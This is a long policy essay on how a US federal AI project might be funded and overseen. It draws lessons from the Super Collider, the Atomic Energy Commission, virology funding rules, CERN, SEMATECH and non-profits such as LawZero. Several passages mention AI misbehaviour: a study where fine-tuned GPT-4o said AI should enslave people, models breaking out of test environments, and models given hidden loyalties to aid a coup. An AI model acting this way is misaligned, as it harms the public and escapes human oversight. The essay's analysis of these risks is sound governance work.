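Federal agencies mostly depend on appropriations, which Congress usually grants one year at a time. A data center takes several years to build, so Congress has to keep agreeing to pay for it.

Congress often does not agree on spending bills in time. It had passed none of its regular ones when fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law keeps agencies running until December 11, largely at last year's level. Any bills not finished before a new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and lawmakers will have to start again.

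Stopgap funding bills are especially bad for construction projects, because their spending is meant to rise. Suppose a federal data center costs $38 billion, with $2 billion for design in the first year and $12 billion a year for construction in the next three. A stopgap in the second year would hold spending at the $2 billion rate, so construction would start late even if nobody in Congress opposed it.

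The Pentagon hoped to avoid this by asking for its $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. It argued that reconciliation suits large one-time investments. MeriTalk reports that House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, says Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The Senate's defense bill moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into ordinary appropriations, but the priorities MeriTalk lists are missile defense, drones and munitions, not AI data centers.

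The best-known American science project to lose its funding is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel about 87 kilometers long near Waxahachie, Texas. In 1987 the Department of Energy expected it to cost about $4.4 billion, but by 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion. The increase came partly from inflation, which the first estimate left out, and partly from a redesign of the magnets. The Clinton administration also proposed to spread construction over three more years, which lowered annual spending but raised the total cost and gave opponents another argument against the project.

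The House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider project in 1992, but the Senate restored its funding. In October 1993 the House again refused to fund it, and Congress cancelled it. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel.

Foreign money might have helped the Superconducting Super Collider, but almost none of the roughly $1.7 billion that the Department of Energy had counted on from other countries arrived. Other governments had little reason to pay for a machine that Americans had already designed and placed in Texas. Belfield's partnership has a similar problem, because it needs allies to pay but would leave the decisions to Washington. He thinks allies would join anyway to get access to advanced AI. They also have bargaining power that the physicists' partners lacked, because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea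 are essential to the chip supply.

Congress could cut an AI project partway through without wasting everything, because half a data center can still train models, whereas half a collider tunnel is useless. But delays would be more wasteful for an AI project than for the collider, because chips go out of date. If chips last about five years, a three-year delay between buying them and switching them on would waste most of their value.

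Apollo depended on yearly votes in Congress, as the failed collider did, but it still reached the moon. NASA received more than 4% of all federal spending at its peak in 1966. Most of the work went to contractors around the country, so many members of Congress had jobs in their districts to protect, while the collider's construction jobs were mostly in one state. Apollo also had a deadline and a rival. However, its funding began to fall before the first landing, and NASA cancelled the last three planned missions.

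The Apollo program suggests that Congress will pay for a huge project while it feels urgent, and a race with another country feels more urgent than safety. Advocates of a safety project may therefore find it easiest to get money by promising to beat China, but if they do, they would later have to explain to Congress why they want to slow down.

The national laboratories are a better model for research with no fixed end. Several date from the 1940s, and they have replaced their supercomputers many times with annual funding, through a series of moderately large machines, each useful by itself, instead of one enormous project. This approach works well for steady research, but laboratories using it would struggle to match a company that triples its computing budget in a year.

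Congress can also commit money in advance. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion over several years, mostly to support chip factories in the United States. A federal AI project funded this way would be much safer from stopgap funding bills and annual bargaining. Its supporters would need to win only one large vote, though the Pentagon has not managed to win one this year.

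### Staff, purchasing and suppliers

Even with money for buildings, a federal project would struggle to match what AI companies pay. The main federal salary scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, with some exceptions. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get anything like that, but many own shares that could make them rich. A contractor that runs a national laboratory can pay more than the civil service but has no valuable shares to offer. Hammond's plan and Belfield's partnership avoid most of this problem by leaving researchers on company payrolls, where their wealth would still depend on the company's success.

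Secrecy would make recruitment harder. RAND, a research institute, ranks protection for model weights on five levels, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third. The top two levels are meant to stop foreign governments, and might require staff to work in cramped, windowless rooms, give up their phones at the door and answer questions about their finances and private lives. Many secure facilities admit only citizens, which would exclude a large share of the field. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive people away. Slower research may be acceptable in a safety project, but losing the best safety researchers would not be.

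Federal purchasing can be slow too, because agencies must usually hold a competition and losing bidders can challenge the result. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. It signed replacement contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, more than four years after first inviting bids. Not every purchase takes this long. Congress could also allow a faster process for AI, but with less protection against waste and favoritism.

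A government-owned project would also buy from the same suppliers as the companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of private ones, and the US-China commission wanted to use that power. Doing so would leave fewer chips for private developers, which might suit a safety project meant to slow them down. But the US government has much less legal power over factories in Taiwan than over a company in California. The Genesis Mission also depends on companies that are giving it computing and access to models, which they could later decide to sell elsewhere.

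## What happens when the government oversees its own research?

A federal AI project would put officials in charge of stopping research that they want to succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had that double role in nuclear power for twenty years, and its record is some of the best American evidence on how such an agency treats safety.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 it opened the field to private companies and told the AEC to both promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that these two jobs proved incompatible inside one agency. They wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory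 work, so they may be inclined to approve of separating the jobs, but the episodes they describe support their conclusion.

Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) felt they were in a race with the Soviet Union. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would side with the Soviets if they won a "nuclear power race". The AEC wanted private companies to build the reactors, but the companies were nervous about costs and accidents, so the commission tried not to scare them off with strict rules. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started.

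In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more fuel than it consumes, but engineers had much less experience with it than with ordinary designs. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that it lacked the information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Before the commissioners decided on the permit, their chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before it started the reactor.

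Walker and Wellock don't think the commissioners were indifferent to safety. A safety doubt was a matter of judgment, and officials found it easier to assume that scientists would resolve it than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. The reactor eventually ran, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Congress responded to the 1956 dispute by changing procedures. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, considered splitting the agency but thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit experts. Instead, a 1957 law made the safety panel permanent, required it to publish its reports on license applications and required public hearings. It also provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor, on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer.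 The government insurance gave accident victims a better chance of compensation, but it also let companies go ahead with reactors they had been unwilling to run at their own risk.

In the early 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave its regulatory staff a separate director and then separate offices, but the same commissioners still controlled the budget. Reactor orders soon rose sharply, and between 1965 and 1970 the staff's caseload grew by about 600% while the staff itself grew by about 50%. In 1967 a task force warned that the containment building around a large reactor might not hold if the core melted, so public safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study such accidents, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which the AEC's chairman called a national priority.

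In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long and differed in other ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep "fully and currently informed". At the time, the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were pressing it to issue licenses faster.

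By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the same agency should not both promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which became the new regulator. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that October. The AEC's research work passed to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

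Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion did not end the argument over how to regulate it. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened under the NRC. Critics have also accused the NRC of excessive caution. A regulator with no duty to promote an industry takes the blame for accidents but gets little credit for plants that open, so it has a reason to refuse approval too often. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC.

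The most useful lesson for AI is that expert advice was not enough. The safety panel did its job in 1956, but the commissioners could overrule it and keep its report private. Congress was also a poor check, because many members of the Joint Committee wanted reactors built faster than the AEC did. Congress would probably put the same pressure on a project set up to beat China to advanced AI.

The AEC is an imperfect comparison because its commercial program licensed private reactors, so the program resembles a public-private partnership more than a government laboratory. Its history is also weak evidence of whether companies would have been more careful without it. The Navy has designed and overseen its own reactors since the 1950s and reports no reactor accident, but its crews live beside the reactors, which gives everyone involved a strong reason to find faults. Few AI researchers would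 be in that position, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside the laboratory. AI overseers would also have less time to reconsider a decision. The AEC could permit construction first and settle its doubts later because a half-built reactor is harmless, but the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during testing.

### Conditions on federal money for virology

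The government often pays others to do virology research, and it controls the dangerous part by attaching conditions to the funding. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, but an altered virus could escape or help someone build a weapon.

From 2012, the government issued several policies that called for extra review of risky projects. Under the 2017 policy, the agency deciding whether to fund a project was also responsible for referring it for review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The new policy took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted, it was unclear which older rules still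 applied.

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a researcher who wants federal money must state in writing whether the work might make an organism more dangerous in any of seven ways. If so, a committee at the researcher's institution assesses the risks and benefits. A national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, whether the project qualifies as dangerous research. The agency cannot fund a project that does. If approved work unexpectedly becomes dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding.

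Those are serious penalties for a university that depends on grants. The funding agencies set up the review body, its members include officials, and it can only make recommendations, although the policy describes it as an independent third party. The body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work poses no such danger, which could help if it does so. The system is too new to have a track record.

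The ban does not cover privately funded research because it applies only as a condition of federal funding. The president can direct agencies to attach conditions to grants under existing law, but needs Congress to prohibit the same experiments for everyone. A footnote in the policy states this limit. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but may continue it. An institution that takes none is only encouraged to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so could hurt its chances of federal money later. Separate laws still require private laboratories to register if they hold certain dangerous pathogens. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that a federal working group will consider controls on private research. It also quotes an official of the American Society for Microbiology, who would prefer spending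 on safer facilities and training to a ban that might block useful research.

Conditions like these would catch much less AI research. Companies pay for nearly all frontier AI, and one that disliked the terms of a federal grant could turn it down. (The virology policy also leaves most purely computational biology outside its ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that it does not forbid the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.)

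### Should there be one national project?

Putting all frontier research into one national project would close that gap, because no private frontier research would be left to escape. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think nobody should be confident about the answer, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

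The clearest benefit of a single project is that it would end racing among American companies. Having several projects also creates more chances for a disastrous mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of making one, the chance that at least one would is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). These numbers are invented, and the calculation favors the single project by assuming it would be as careful as each of the five. Davidson and Hadshar point out, however, that regulation could slow a race between companies, and that rivals sometimes compete to look responsible or expose each other's faults. Developers can also learn from one another's accidents, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's.

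A federal project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan, and a large bureaucracy might slow the American project. A promise to beat China would also make it harder to pause.

A single federal program could also commit the whole country to a bad technical choice. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, an opinion article by a former Los Alamos employee, argues that this happened at the AEC. It blames Milton Shaw, the official who narrowed the civilian reactor program to the fast breeder, for lasting damage to safety.

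Davidson and Hadshar see information security advantages in a single project, which would have fewer systems to defend and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might start attacking it earlier. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government could not provide or require strong security at several companies, although they say they are not experts on this.

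### Secrecy and the risk of war

Supporters of a race to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task, believe that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if these beliefs are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack the data centers first, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons. Secrecy would not easily prevent this, because a rival that can't steal the research may see an attack as its only option, while one that can will keep up and the United States will lose its lead. Hiding the whole project is also unlikely to work, since a rival could watch the construction, power use and movements of researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple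 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman think both countries could still avoid the race, because each would prefer that neither built superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs like these:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
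| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so even very imperfect inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 1/2.

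The argument depends on the payoffs, though. If American leaders thought that racing alone was worth 12, because they expected to control the AI and dominate China, they would race even if they were sure China would not. The argument also assumes that inspectors can detect a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect one to need enormous, visible data centers. But training has been getting more efficient quickly, and they acknowledge that this, or spreading training across many sites, would make a project harder to detect.

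### Who would control the project?

An AI that could overpower foreign armies could also help whoever controlled it overpower opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman worry that a project leader, a company or part of the security services could use it to stage a coup. A single government project would give a president particular advantages, because its managers would probably answer to the White House and no rival American developer would have comparable models. Davidson and Hadshar add that without competing developers, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to detect a hidden loyalty in the model, such as a tendency to secretly obey one person. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the most extreme case, in which the first successful project becomes a de facto world government.

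A president must face voters and obey courts, while the head of an AI company does not have to win a public election. This is an advantage of government-run research, but voters and judges can only act on what they know. In 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash to protect military secrets. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. A classified AI project could hide its mistakes in the same way.

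Leaving the work with companies is not necessarily safer. If one company got far enough ahead, a few of its executives could hold much of the power that people fear a president would have. To reduce this risk, Davidson and Hadshar suggest outside oversight of the leading company, cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best, and requiring it to sell somewhat weaker models to rivals. These measures would preserve competition, but giving more people the weights would also make dangerous models harder to contain.

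Some people who want to stop the research would give the government a smaller role. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power. It opposes both government and private superintelligence. A ban keeps the technology out of a president's hands, but it also gives up the technology's benefits and needs other countries to cooperate.

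How someone weighs these tradeoffs depends partly on which disaster they think is more likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and worry more about people seizing power. A reader who thinks the first danger is much larger might reasonably accept more concentration of power in exchange for a better chance of slowing down.

### Safeguards and their record

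The AEC's history suggests giving a safety authority its own leadership, its own budget and the right to publish its findings. The closest existing example may be the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The board sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, but it cannot close a site. In 1994 it urged the department to deal with unstable plutonium left over from weapons production, and the department did much of that work, often late. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to its sites and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal right to enter. A board overseeing AI would need powers that take effect faster, including the right to halt a test, because a model could cause harm before a secretary responded to a recommendation.

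Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing from inside an agency and report to its head and Congress. They can expose errors that secrecy would otherwise hide. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser. However, inspectors general mostly investigate after the event, and a president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

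Congressional access has a mixed record too. The AEC withheld important safety information from the Joint Committee even though the law entitled the committee to it. Congress has similar rights to information from the intelligence agencies, and the Senate intelligence committee used its access to document the CIA's torture of prisoners. But it published its findings in December 2014, almost six years after the program ended. To oversee an AI project, members would need their own technical staff and direct access to test results, since briefings from the project's managers would leave them dependent on the people they were supposed to check.

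Divided control works well against a lone insider. American nuclear forces require at least two people to carry out a launch, so no single officer can fire a missile, but the president alone can order a launch. A similar rule for an AI model could stop one employee from copying its weights or changing its goals, but it would not restrain a president unless someone outside the executive branch also had to approve. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. No developer has shown that it can guarantee this in a very powerful model.

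Davidson and Hadshar suggest a different division of work. A central project would only train the most capable models and test their safety, and competing companies would adapt and sell them. The project could not then keep the best AI for itself or decide alone how people used it. But Davidson and Hadshar have not found a convincing way to hold such a project to its limits once it is powerful enough to ignore them.

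## What can universities and non-profit consortia do?

Universities and non-profits could build frontier models in place of companies, do safety research on companies' models, or run shared computers and tests for many researchers. Building frontier models costs hundreds of times as much as the other two jobs, so anyone proposing a plan for non-profit research has to specify which job they mean.

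### What each job requires

A rich university could perhaps pay for one final training run, but not for the experiments that lead up to it. Harvard, the richest American university, had an endowment of about $57 billion in 2025, not much more than OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026.

Even with enough money, a non-profit developer would not necessarily be safer. It has no shareholders pressing for growth, but it is usually more judgment-proof than a large company. In the earlier example, a non-profit with $200 million would expect to lose only $2 million from the accident, compared with the company's $5 billion. Researchers at a non-profit may also race to be first for the sake of their reputations.

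Universities have managed huge and dangerous projects before. The University of California ran the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory by itself from 1943 to 2006, but the government owned the laboratory, paid for it and set its mission, so it was really a federal project.

Safety research can be much cheaper. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at universities and non-profits, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions that had nothing to do with code. Some of its answers called for AI to enslave people. The researchers did not need a frontier developer's computers, but they relied on OpenAI selling access to the model and letting customers retrain it. Outsiders could not have done the same with the unreleased model behind most of the July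 2026 break-in.

A shared testing body can also be small. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and publishes the results. A core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists runs the tests, according to the law professor Frazier (2024) in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. Federal regulators use the findings to update their safety standards. The institute can test cars without the manufacturer's permission because anyone can buy them, but a body testing an AI model before its release needs the developer's permission or a law that compels the developer to cooperate.

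### Who pays for the main bodies?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that many of them could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and other federal agencies and companies contribute many of the resources. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* counted 14 agencies and 28 private partners in 2025, and GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot program, which began in January 2024, reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

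In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent version of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource with a computing center at the University of Texas. The award is $35 million over five years. It pays for coordination and support but not for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended a budget of $2.6 billion, and Frazier points out that even this would have served only about 19,000 users. He also expects Congress to put research that helps the United States compete ahead of research into risks.

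The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a charity in Seattle, builds its own models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. According to GeekWire, one of the Allen family's funds is still a major funder, and his sister, Jody Allen, sits on the board. In 2025 Ai2 won $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia to build open models for scientists over five years. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving it about $5 million more, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop a climate model.

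Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its model weights, so outsiders can study how training produced a model's behavior, which they can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. But its models are small. The research agent in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, released in December 2026, has 4 billion weights, while some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion. Small models suit researchers with modest computers, but they may not show the dangers that appear only in the most capable ones.

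Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability of events without having goals of its own. Developers could use the system to check another model's proposed actions and block any whose estimated chance of causing harm exceeded a chosen limit.

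LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, the organization's training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The method never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its answers, so the system should not learn to manipulate people. The argument does not show that a real, very capable system would meet those conditions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

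In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero has an independent board chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, and will get its own computers in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

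None of these bodies comes close to a frontier developer's computing power. The table's chip counts for the two largest awards assume that all the money goes to a data center costing about $76,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the building and equipment. That cost is based on $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site with about 500,000 chips. The figures for the two European computers, which researchers and companies will share, come from IT-Online.

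| Computer or award | Approximate number of AI chips |
| --- | --- |
| Mimer, a shared computer in Sweden | 400 |
| HammerHAI, a shared computer in Germany | Over 850 |
| Ai2's $152 million award, if all spent on computing | 2,000 |
| LawZero's C$300 million, if all spent on computing | Under 3,000 |
| Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 |
| One-gigawatt company data center | 500,000 |

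The table overstates the computing capacity of Ai2 and LawZero, because their budgets must also cover staff. LawZero wants to grow to more than 200 people, according to Hemmadi (2026). Chips also differ in power, so the counts are only a rough guide. But the gap is more than 150-fold, which is too large for those details to matter. It rules out building frontier models on anything like the current budgets, but not doing useful safety research.

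### A CERN for AI

Several countries could pool their money, as the members of CERN do for particle physics. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a CERN for AI as part of global AI governance. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared CERN to a €20 billion plan to build large data centers for Europe's scientists and companies. Cheaper computing for companies could speed up dangerous work as easily as safe work.

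In *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Frazier calls for an international body that studies only the risks of AI, though he admits the plan is "idealized". He argues that such research needs steady funding, a wide range of experts and independence from commercial and national interests, and that no single country is likely to provide all three. Other governments would also be more likely to trust findings that their own experts had helped produce.

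CERN divides most of its costs among its members in proportion to their average national income over the latest three years with available figures. Each country has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays, and CERN doesn't guarantee that it will spend a country's contribution on that country's companies. Frazier reports that some governments pay from their foreign policy budgets, which politicians are less likely to cut. Several also closed their own physics laboratories and moved the resources to CERN.

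This system has kept a very expensive laboratory running for seven decades. In the early 1990s, CERN was planning a collider similar to the American one in Texas at nearly one-eighth of the cost, partly because it could reuse an existing tunnel, and members of Congress who opposed the Texas collider probably knew this.

It would be hard to persuade Congress to accept the same rules for AI. If the United States joined the 27 countries of the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan under those rules, it would pay about half of the cost, because it has about half of the group's economic output, but it would have only one of 31 votes. At CERN, the largest contributor, Germany, pays only about a fifth. Governments also had little to lose by sharing particle physics, whereas they see AI as a source of wealth and military power. Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice.

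Open publication is another problem. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". Publishing does little harm in particle physics, because hardly anyone could use the results to build a weapon. A paper on how an AI model broke out of its test environment could help other developers improve their defenses, but it could also help someone build a model that attacks computers.

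A laboratory could publish the defense first and hold back details of the attack. Computer security researchers already do something like this. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, and most makers meet the deadline. This approach depends on someone being able to repair the flaw, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An AI laboratory would therefore need a committee with the power to withhold some results indefinitely, and the laboratory's member countries would have to agree on who could read them.

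Frazier thinks the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a more realistic model. Its experts review published research instead of doing their own, and write reports whose summaries governments approve by consensus. This is cheap and needs no shared laboratory, but each round takes six or seven years, which is far too slow for AI. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, does a similar job more quickly and first appeared in January 2025. However, a review of published research can't replace experiments, and reviewers may never see the tests that companies keep private.

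### What SEMATECH's members would share

The best American evidence on research consortia comes from the computer chip industry. By the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing much of the memory chip market to Japanese rivals. In 1987 fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM and AT&T, formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Pentagon roughly matched their contributions with about $100 million a year, and federal support totaled about $870 million when it ended in 1996.

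SEMATECH's members first planned to develop advanced manufacturing methods together. But they competed on those methods, so they were reluctant to share their best ones. SEMATECH soon moved most of its effort to helping the companies that supplied chipmaking equipment. It tested their machines, paid for improvements and helped set common standards. The members all bought from these suppliers, so they could all benefit without revealing their chip designs or manufacturing methods. Members also lent engineers to SEMATECH, and those engineers took what they learned back to their employers.

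Some companies disliked the change. Three of the fourteen members left in the early 1990s, and smaller chipmakers outside the consortium complained that taxpayers were subsidizing their larger competitors.

American chipmakers regained the largest share of the world market in 1993, but SEMATECH may not deserve much of the credit. Intel was selling huge numbers of processors, South Korean firms were taking memory sales from Japan, and a 1986 trade agreement had opened the Japanese market a little. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan found that a sample of SEMATECH's projects had paid off well for members, though their estimates relied on what the members reported.

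In 1996, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year. The most likely explanation is that members stopped paying separately for the same work. If so, SEMATECH made research more efficient, but its members had enough to gain that they might have paid for the consortium without the government. They continued it without federal money after 1996.

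An AI consortium could probably get developers to share tools for containing models during tests, because they all need such tools and sharing them would reveal little about how each company trains its models. The history of SEMATECH, the chipmakers' consortium, gives much less reason to expect developers to share their weights, training methods or embarrassing test results. SEMATECH also never had the power to stop a member from making a chip. A similar body for AI could make careful developers safer but would have no control over a reckless one, and it could speed up the race among developers if it lowered the cost of all AI research.

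### Getting members to pay

Developers would also be tempted to free-ride by letting others pay for research that benefits everyone, such as the $100 million containment method in the earlier example. One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only if all five developers sign. Each then pays $20 million to save $40 million, and none can gain by refusing, because the method would not exist without its signature. If the government matched their money, each would pay only $10 million.

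The agreement works less well if a sixth developer appears, because that developer could stay out and use the method for free once the others publish it. SEMATECH limited this problem by giving its members benefits that outsiders did not get, such as early access to new equipment. Some shared computers similarly tie access to investment. The German machine HammerHAI, for example, will divide computing time between its European and German backers in proportion to what each invested, according to HLRS, the Stuttgart computing center building it.

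That rule suits computing time, which the owners can easily withhold, but it is a poor fit for safety methods because the public is safer if non-members use them too. A compulsory charge on all large developers, or public funding, makes more sense for those methods. Voluntary payments have been small so far. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up in 2023, announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million with help from charities. OpenAI spent about 500 times as much on research computing in 2024.

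### Credit, staff and dependence

Academics build careers by publishing new results, which encourages them to spread safety methods but gives them little reason to repeat someone else's test or report that a model behaved as expected. Some journals address this by offering registered reports, which they agree to publish based on the study's question and method, before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference, but it does seem to help get negative results published.

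Companies also hire away many of the people who could do the research. About 70% of new American and Canadian PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to a 2023 analysis by Nur Ahmed and colleagues. GeekWire reports that Ai2 lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft in March 2026, though it still released new tools and models in November.

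Non-profits can't match company pay, but they can offer better computers, freedom to publish and joint posts with industry. Companies can also lend them staff for a few years, as SEMATECH's members did. This avoids the need to match salaries, but borrowed researchers may be reluctant to criticize an employer they will return to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has kept its core researchers for decades on average, though car engineers don't have to turn down salaries as high as those at AI companies. LawZero's attempt to hire more than 200 people will be a better test of whether non-profits can compete with AI companies for staff.

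Donors can withdraw funding quickly. In 2017 the Trump administration withdrew about $2 million from the IPCC, nearly half of its annual operating budget, and other countries and the panel's reserves had to cover the gap. Long grants from several sources give some protection. When Ai2's chief executive left, the board said the institute's five-year award from NSF and Nvidia was not affected.

A non-profit with several funders may still find that they want the same thing. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Its largest backers are now two governments that hope it will strengthen their own technology industries. In July 2026 it also received computing from Nvidia, which makes most of its money selling chips to the companies whose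 models LawZero wants to restrain. There is no sign that any of these backers has interfered, but a safety finding that called for much less computing might make Nvidia less willing to support LawZero.

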